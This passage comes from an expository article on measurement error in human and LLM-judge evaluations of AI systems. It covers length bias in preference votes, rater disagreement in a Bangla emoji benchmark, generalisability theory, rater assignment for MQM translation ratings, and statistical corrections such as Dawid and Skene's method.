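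Simple inattention doesn't explain the result either. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of workers, the researchers paired some answers with the wrong question, and the workers rated these mismatched answers lower more than 97% of the time. They were reading the answers, but most apparently didn't check the facts when the text was worded confidently. Subject experts may be harder to fool, but the study didn't test this.

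### Is a longer answer a better one?

Length is the best-documented feature of this kind. In *Polyrating*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) estimated how several features of an answer influenced votes in Chatbot Arena, after allowing for the overall strength of each model. The longer of two answers gained an average of 41 rating points from the difference in length. Under the paper's rating formula, 41 points turn an even match into about 53% to 47%, which is hardly visible in single votes. But the first and tenth models on the leaderboard were 50 points apart, so this preference could move a model through most of the top ten if its answers were consistently longer.

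Other features mattered less. Easily readable text gained 11 points and a cheerful tone gained 8, while formal text lost 15. The position of an answer on the screen made a difference of only about 3 points.

The voters may still have been right, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality with the help of practising lawyers. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work, such as client emails and arguments against a brief, at three levels of quality. The 51 lawyers who took part had a median of ten years' experience. When they compared two versions of the same task, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, though it was usually also longer.

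For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker version at a different length, so that whichever text had been longer was now shorter than the other. Returning lawyers judged the new pairs. If being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' original preference for the better version, measured above chance, was associated with length. Applied to all the comparisons, that would account for about 11 of the 17 points above an even split. Without the effect of length, the lawyers would have preferred the better version only about 56% of the time.

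Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as pure bias, since good legal work often has to cover exceptions and awkward cases, which takes space. A regenerated version that grew longer may also have gained some substance. A version counts as "better" here only because a prompt asked for better work, although an experienced attorney found the resulting differences realistic. Still, length evidently influences even raters with years of practice.

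In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Hindi-speaking annotators chose the longer response as more relevant 85.6% of the time. We can't tell how much of this preference was error without knowing how often the longer response really was more relevant.

A preference for longer answers does little harm to a comparison if no system consistently writes longer answers than the others. In *AudioJudge* (2025), all the models used as judges preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equal, but their rankings of the systems still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. The preference mainly affected close calls, about a fifth of the data, and favoured no particular system. The same reasoning applies to human raters, so comparing the average length of each system's output is a useful first check.

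### An audit of emoji ratings

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, examined what happens when raters differ both in strictness and in what they like. They audited their own benchmark, in which eight language models expressed the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated how well all eight models' emojis fitted all 290 Bangla sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 ratings.

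This design rules out uneven workloads. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, but the generous rater scored the same sentences for every model. Even so, agreement between the raters was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.014.

The researchers first used the usual analysis, averaging the three ratings of each output and testing each pair of models for a significant difference across the 290 sentences. Of the 28 pairs, 19 differed significantly, and 13 still did after a correction for multiple tests. Gemma-3-27B had the highest average rating, 3.67, and Grok-4-Fast had the lowest, 3.33.

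They then treated the raters as the unit of analysis. For each pair of models, they reduced each rater's scores to one number, the average difference between the two models across all the sentences. They tested whether the three numbers were consistent enough to expect a similar result from other raters, and none of the 28 pairs passed. All three raters agreed on which model was better in only 5 pairs, compared with about 7 expected if each rater had tossed a coin.

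An analysis of variance leads to the same conclusion. The differences between models were large relative to the leftover noise in single ratings (F = 18.62, p < 10⁻¹⁶), but they were smaller than chance alone would typically produce relative to how much the raters disagreed about the models (F = 0.59, p = 0.76).

Both tests are valid, but they address different questions. Testing across sentences shows whether these three people, as a group, would prefer the same model on new sentences, and they probably would. Testing across raters shows whether other Bangla speakers would share the preference, which is what readers of a leaderboard usually want to know. But with only three raters, the average difference must be more than 4.3 times its standard error to be significant. The test therefore has little power to detect a difference, so the result is not evidence that the models are equally good.

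The ranking depended heavily on which raters were on the panel. Gemma led with the full panel and kept its lead when the researchers left out the second rater. Claude-3-Haiku came first without the first rater, but without the third, Mistral-Large came first and Claude-3-Haiku came last.

### The effect of two extra emojis

Much of the original ranking followed output length, measured in emojis per sentence. Grok-4-Fast averaged 2.58 and Gemma averaged 4.95. Across the eight models, average length accounted for 78.7% of the variance in average ratings. In a statistical model of individual ratings, each extra emoji corresponded to 0.159 points, so the 0.34-point gap between the best and worst models was equivalent to about two emojis.

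Sadab and Sakhawat then compared models only where two of them had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence, which left 2,599 comparisons. Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first, with a 60.3% win rate, and Grok-4-Fast rose from last to fourth. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.12, and Gemma fell only from first to second, so the researchers overstate the change when they say it reverses the leaderboard.

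I would not trust the new ranking much either. It uses ratings from the same three people, so the objection that other raters might disagree applies equally. It also uses an odd selection of sentences, because a model that usually gives two emojis and one that usually gives five can give the same number only when at least one of them departs from its usual number.

An extra emoji raised one rater's score by 0.329 points and another's by 0.085, but had no clear effect on the third's. The panel's apparent preference for more emojis therefore came mostly from one rater. That preference may not have been an error, because the raters were judging how well the emojis captured the sentence's emotion, and someone could reasonably think that five emojis capture a mixed emotion better than two.

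### Why more sentences would not help

The usual response to noisy ratings is to collect more of them. Sadab and Sakhawat use a formula from generalisability theory, a branch of statistics about the reliability of measurements, to show when this fails. For $n_p$ sentences and $n_r$ raters who all rate everything, the reliability of the systems' average scores is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{n_p\,n_r}}$$

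G is 1 when the averages reflect only real differences between systems, and 0 when they reflect none. In the numerator, $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the systems' true quality. The other terms in the denominator are three sources of noise:

- $\sigma_{sr}^2$ measures how much raters differ about which systems are good.
- $\sigma_{ps}^2$ measures how much the systems' relative quality changes from sentence to sentence.
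- $\sigma_{psr}^2$ is whatever remains, including slips of attention.

General leniency does not appear, because here it affects every system alike.

Rating more sentences reduces the last two sources but not $\sigma_{sr}^2 / n_r$, which reflects raters' different preferences among the systems. In the emoji data, that term is about 0.023, while the leftover noise, already averaged over 870 ratings per model, contributes only about 0.0007. With three raters, the 0.023 would remain even with half a million sentences.

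The researchers put the reliability of their benchmark at 0.336. They calculate that the same 290 sentences would need 27 raters to reach 0.8, a common standard, and 70 to reach 0.9.

Even 0.336 seems too high. The average ratings of the eight models have a variance of about 0.014. If the models were all equally good, the raters' disagreement alone would be expected to produce a variance of about 0.023. The observed variance is smaller, so the usual estimate of $\sigma_s^2$ would be zero, and so would G. Twenty-seven raters might be enough if the models really differ, but these data are not good evidence that they do.

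### Would the same happen with experts?

The three emoji raters were fluent speakers of similar age, all university-educated. Their task was very subjective, and they had no detailed protocol with categories and examples. Professional translators who mark errors under MQM may therefore disagree to a different extent.

Data from Riley and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between professional raters averages out over more text. They compared how pairs of professionals ranked the same systems over all the documents both had rated. The average rank correlation was 0.69 for 15 English–German systems and 0.85 for 13 English–Chinese ones, which means that two raters put roughly 85% and 92% of system pairs in the same order. On a single document, the correlations were only 0.40 and 0.29. For the emoji raters, the correlations corresponding to those over all documents were −0.36, 0.00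 and 0.07.

Some of the professionals' advantage comes from the systems they rated. Riley and colleagues note that many pairs differed so much in quality that almost any evaluation would have detected the difference. Under the formula, three raters cannot bring G to 0.8, however many sentences they rate, if $\sigma_{sr}^2$ is more than three quarters of $\sigma_s^2$. Experts can keep $\sigma_{sr}^2$ small by following the same instructions, but $\sigma_s^2$ depends on the systems and shrinks as they become more alike. Three professionals could be enough to rank a mix of strong and weak systems but too few to rank the best four or five, even if they rated every sentence in the test set.

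## Whether rating error can be reduced or modelled

The organisers of an evaluation can prevent a good deal of rating error with little effort by choosing carefully who rates which texts, and how often. Researchers can also try to estimate the remaining error from the finished ratings and correct for it, but this is harder.

### How often would a repeat give the same ranking?

Riley and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 segment ratings from 13 professional translators to compare ways of organising an evaluation. For each document, three of the translators rated every system's translation. The researchers could then simulate a smaller evaluation by drawing some of these ratings, repeat this with a different draw, and check whether the two system rankings matched.

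Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that a repeat evaluation will keep the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the original. The differences need not be significant again. Suppose system A was significantly better than B and C in the original, but B and C did not differ significantly. A repeat that ranks them A, C, B meets the condition, but one that ranks them C, A, B does not, because C is now ahead of A.

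A single contradiction counts as failure, however many other pairs match. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because many of their systems were easy to tell apart. One drawback is that an evaluation with no significant differences always counts as confirmed. The drawback probably didn't affect their advice, since about a dozen other measures led to the same conclusions.

### Who should rate what

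Having one rater assess every system's translation of a document gave the clearest gain. For English–German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations to raters without restrictions. Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less. This evens out differences in how strict raters are, but not in how difficult documents are.

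Riley and colleagues also recommend that raters share the work equally. Doing so made the English–German rankings more stable, but the English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. The English–Chinese raters largely agreed about the systems over many documents but disagreed about single documents, so having one person rate many documents gave a steadier result than having several people rate a few each.

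Giving raters equal shares of the work still seems wiser, because the simulated repeats all used the same small pool of translators. A real repeat might use other people, and a ranking based mostly on one rater's scores depends on that rater's preferences. If one of six raters does half the work and the others do a tenth each, the panel averages out individual preferences only about as well as three or four raters with equal shares would.

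Rescaling each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness helped most when the evaluation did not follow the other recommendations. The gain was often small when every rater had seen all systems' versions of the same documents. Riley and colleagues also tried giving more weight to raters who marked more errors, assuming that the errors experts mark are mostly real but that some experts miss more than others. This brought little benefit when translations were assigned to raters without restrictions.

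### More texts, more ratings or more raters

In the simulations, spending a fixed budget on one rating per document always produced a more stable ranking than spending it on two ratings each for half as many documents.

This is consistent with the emoji study, in which more sentences could not make up for having only three raters. The number of people on a panel and the number of ratings per text are separate choices. For example, twelve translators can each rate a twelfth of the texts, so that every text has one rating and the result still reflects twelve people's preferences.

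The reliability formula from the emoji study makes this clear with a small change. Suppose $n_r$ raters share $n_p$ texts equally, each text gets $k$ ratings, and whoever rates a text rates every system's version of it. The noise in a system's average then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{k\,n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r}.$$

The number of ratings per system is $k\,n_p$, so a fixed budget determines the first term. Spreading that budget over more texts reduces the middle term, but only adding raters reduces the last. The table shows the result for invented variances of 0.06, 6 and 12.

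| Texts | Ratings per text | Raters | Ratings per system | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 3 | 600 | 0.060 |
| 600 | 1 | 3 | 600 | 0.050 |
| 600 | 1 | 12 | 600 | 0.035 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 3 | 6,000 | 0.023 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 12 | 6,000 | 0.008 |

Second ratings are more valuable when the aim is to judge single texts. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used data on offensive and toxic language to simulate tests of programs that predict people's ratings. When they scored a program by its average distance from the human ratings, adding ratings per text helped more than adding texts. When they counted how often one program came closer than another, adding texts helped more, because a small change in the human average rarely changes which program is closer.

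A researcher who ranks systems may need only one rating per text, while one who tests how closely a metric predicts people's scores may need many. Homan and colleagues suggest up to 100, though their simulation doesn't account for one person usually rating many texts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) does, and finds that more ratings are needed. For one measure on the DICES chatbot safety data, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. Opinions about safety probably vary more than MQM marks do, so these numbers may be too high for translation.

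If each text is rated only once, agreement between raters can't be measured. A sensible compromise is to have a second rater rate a small random sample of the texts, using many different pairs of raters. This gives an imprecise estimate, but that is much better than none. If the two ratings agree on 80% of 200 such texts, the true agreement is probably between about 74% and 86%. If the raters' mistakes are independent and equally common, that range means each rater is wrong between 8% and 15% of the time.

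### Two translations on one screen

A rater can mark a mistake in one translation and overlook the same mistake in the next. Song and colleagues tested whether this happens less when raters see two translations together. The same three professionals rated each text with ordinary MQM, with MQM on two translations side by side, and by choosing the better of two translations without marking errors.

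| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared mistakes marked consistently, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared mistakes marked consistently, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |

The large improvement is in consistency, which also rose for translations that the raters had not seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Practice may explain part of this, since the ordinary MQM ratings date from 2023 and the others from 2024. But it doesn't explain as easily why consistency rose most for translations that the raters saw together.

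Consistent marks can still be wrong, although a rater who misjudges both translations alike does less harm to the comparison.

Seeing two translations together may also help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. For Chinese–English, raters marked more major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side. They had earlier put some of these errors in another category, but Song and colleagues checked 50 segments from one system and found many that raters had not marked at all under ordinary MQM.

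The three methods put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. The order of the tenth pair changed when raters only made a choice, but the difference there was not significant. However, the methods gave different results on significance for five of the ten pairs. For a human German translation against one by GPT-4, the p-value was 0.04 with ordinary MQM, 0.41 with side-by-side MQM and 0.03 with choices. When two systems are close, whether one is "significantly better" can therefore depend on the rating method.

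Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better output without marking errors costs about a third less than MQM. This suits someone who only needs a ranking, but it leaves no error marks to check later.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

Better design cannot help with ratings that already exist, but researchers can try to estimate how often each rater was wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for patient records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew the true answers.

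Suppose three translators each decide whether 1,400 translations contain a major error.

| Who reported a major error | Translations |
|---|---|
| All three | 91 |
| Raters 1 and 2 | 99 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 99 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 19 |
| Rater 1 alone | 171 |
| Rater 2 alone | 91 |
| Rater 3 alone | 91 |
| Nobody | 739 |

The method needs a first estimate of the truth, which can be the majority vote. By majority vote, 308 translations contain a major error. Rater 1 reported a major error in 289 of these (94%), while raters 2 and 3 each did so in 209 (68%). Rater 1 also reported major errors in 16% of the other translations, while raters 2 and 3 each did so in 8%.

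These rates give a better guess at which translations contain errors. Raters 2 and 3 seem to miss about a third of errors, so for the 171 translations that only rater 1 reported, the estimated probability of an error rises from 0 to 17%. The method then recalculates all the raters' error rates, counting each of those translations as 17% of an error, and uses the new rates to revise the probabilities. It repeats these two steps, a procedure Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", until the numbers stop changing.

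In this example, the numbers settle at 400 translations with a major error. Rater 1 found 90% of them and the other two found half each. All three wrongly reported an error in 10% of the sound translations. The translations that only rater 1 reported should then include

$$400 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 90$$

with a major error and

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 81$$

without one. The probability of an error is therefore 90/171, or 53%, so rater 1 is slightly more likely to be right than the two who saw nothing wrong. A majority vote would have dismissed all 171 reports.

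Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, used the method on a task in which up to 25 crowd workers chose the meaning of a word in a sentence. For most sentences, the model gave one meaning a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. They also point out that a biased rater can still be useful. If someone is too quick to report errors, the model gives less weight to those reports and more to the same person's approval. It gives no weight to a rater whose answers are unrelated to the text.

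The method generally needs at least three ratings of each text. Two raters who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. The counts of these combinations must add up to the number of texts, so only three of them are independent. But there are five unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the share of texts with an error. With three raters, there are seven independent counts and seven unknowns. Evaluators who follow the advice to collect single ratings therefore need extra ratings for some texts to use this method.

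### When raters share a mistake

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. A fluent mistranslation that nearly every rater misses breaks that assumption.

Suppose another 200 of the translations that nobody reported contain that kind of error. The table of counts stays the same, so the method still estimates that there are 400 errors and that rater 1 found 90% of them. There are actually 600, and rater 1 found 60%.

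The result can be even more misleading when most raters share a habit and one doesn't. For example, two crowd workers who distrust free translations might agree with each other 95% of the time, but each agree with a professional only 75% of the time. If the two answers are equally easy to get wrong, the model that best fits these figures would estimate that the crowd workers are wrong about 3% of the time and the professional about 24%, and so would give less weight to the professional, the only rater without the habit.

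Researchers can build models that allow for difficult texts or for raters who tend to make the same mistakes. But when nobody reports an error, no model lets researchers determine from the ratings alone whether there was none or everyone missed it. They need a trusted outside check, such as planted errors, facts that anyone can look up, or a sample of texts that several experts examine at length and discuss.

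### Correcting a win rate

With a trusted check, researchers can measure how often raters are wrong and adjust the win rate accordingly. If raters again recognise A's better outputs with probability $a$ and B's with probability $b$, Gao and colleagues recover the true win rate $p$ from the observed rate $q$ with

$$p = \frac{q + b - 1}{a + b - 1}.$$

In the earlier case, raters recognised the better output 95% of the time when it was A's but only 80% of the time when it was B's, and A appeared to win 54% of the time. The formula gives A a true win rate of (0.5375 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 45%, so B is really ahead.

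Nobody knows $a$ and $b$ exactly. A rater who gets 18 of 20 checked comparisons right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 70% and 97%. Gao and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian version of the formula. They draw plausible values for $a$, $b$ and $q$ at random, calculate $p$, and repeat this 10,000 times to get a range of likely win rates. They also tried a Bayesian form of Dawid and Skene's method.

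They tested both on language models that acted as judges, with human ratings as the trusted check, and the results were mixed. For news summaries, the judges' uncorrected win rates were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and a correction learned from human ratings of other systems reduced this to 11. For one set of stories, the best correction of this kind left the average error unchanged at about 8 points, and a correction made without any human ratings increased it to 13. Once people had rated about 30% of the comparisons in question, the corrected rates were generally more accurate than the uncorrected ones.

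In one set-up, Gemini 1.0 Pro recognised the better output 80% of the time when it came from one system and 43% of the time when it came from the other. Then $a + b - 1$ is only 0.23, and dividing by 0.23 makes any error in $q$ more than four times as large. Judges such as Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 are long out of date, but the formula has the same weakness with any judge or rater.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate when the LLM judge was substantially biased. Several correction methods produced intervals that contained it about 90% of the time.

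### How many checks a correction needs

The same mathematics applies to human raters. Suppose ordinary raters judge 1,000 comparisons, and a group of senior experts adjudicates 100 of them by discussing each one and settling on a verdict. If we treat these verdicts as correct, we can estimate A's true win rate of 45% in several ways.

- The ordinary ratings alone are off by about 9 points, and more of them won't help.
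- The formula is typically off by about 5 points, because 100 verdicts give only rough estimates of $a$ and $b$.
- The share of A's wins among the 100 verdicts is also typically off by about 5 points.
- A simpler correction finds how much the ordinary ratings and the verdicts differ on the 100 shared comparisons, and adjusts the ordinary win rate by that amount. It is typically off by about 4 points.

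The formula is thus no better here than ignoring the ordinary ratings. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, where they used language models to mark other models' answers to exam questions. Even under ideal conditions, correcting the marker took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of 56 combinations of models, and it never did so for questions with images.

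A correction can also make the estimate worse when raters' mistakes favour neither system. If raters are right 90% of the time for both, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%. A correction based on 100 adjudicated comparisons removes this 2-point bias but adds a random error of about 4 points from estimating $a$ and $b$. Reducing that error to 1 point takes roughly 1,400 adjudicated comparisons.

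Comparing systems also takes more calibration than scoring a single one. Deriu and colleagues found that a metric's error rates differed for every pair of systems, so researchers have to measure them separately for each pair, which means 45 pairs for ten systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that the assumptions behind a correction may hold for one model and not for another.

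### When the check contains errors too

Methods for correcting automatic judges usually treat human ratings as true. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from human labels, and Gao and colleagues assume that their human ratings represent those of an average expert.

Choi and colleagues show in an appendix how to correct human labels in much the same way as the judge's. Researchers use a smaller adjudicated set to measure how often people accept correct and incorrect answers, then use those rates to correct the human labels before calibrating the judge. Collecting more ordinary human labels cannot remove the uncertainty caused by a small adjudicated set. The method also fails if the judge and the people tend to overlook the same errors. It handles only answers that are either right or wrong, and Choi and colleagues have not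 tested it on real human mistakes.

Deriu and colleagues said in 2023 that they would add human uncertainty to their model, which also handles ties, but no published version appears to do so. This is difficult because there are more unknowns than independent numbers to estimate them from. One person and one metric, each recording a win, tie or loss, can produce nine combinations, whose frequencies give eight independent numbers. The 14 unknowns are six error rates for the person, six for the metric, and the true win and tie rates.

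Three human ratings of each comparison would give 26 independent numbers for 20 unknowns, so Dawid and Skene's method could estimate the raters' error rates without an answer key. SummEval already has ratings from three experts for every summary. Researchers could convert each expert's scores into separate preferences instead of averaging them, estimate error rates from those preferences, and use the rates in the Deriu model. This would account for each expert's individual mistakes, but not for the faulty summaries that all three had rated as consistent.

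### What each remedy costs and which errors it reduces

| Remedy | Main cost | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater sees every system's version of a text | Almost none | Differences in strictness | Preferences for one system's style |
| More texts | One more rating per system for each text | Slips of attention, and luck in the choice of texts | Preferences and habits of the raters |
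| More raters | Recruitment and training | Individual preferences | Habits that all raters share |
| Side-by-side MQM | Probably little, as the marking task is the same | Mistakes marked in one translation but missed in another | Misjudgements that affect both translations |
| Review of finished marks | Another reading of every text | Omissions and false alarms | Errors that reviewers also miss |
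| Dawid and Skene's method | At least three ratings of each text | Careless or biased individual raters | Mistakes that raters share |
| Correction with a trusted check | Often hundreds of adjudicated comparisons per pair of systems | Systematic errors, including shared ones | Errors in the check itself |

A team that can collect 1,200 ratings to compare two systems could hire ten translators and have each rate both systems' versions of 50 texts. That takes 1,000 ratings, leaving 200 for second ratings of both versions of 100 texts. This is probably enough if one system is far ahead.

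If the systems are close, the team should also pay for adjudication of a random sample of all the texts. Adjudicating only the texts on which two raters disagreed would miss any mistake that both raters made.
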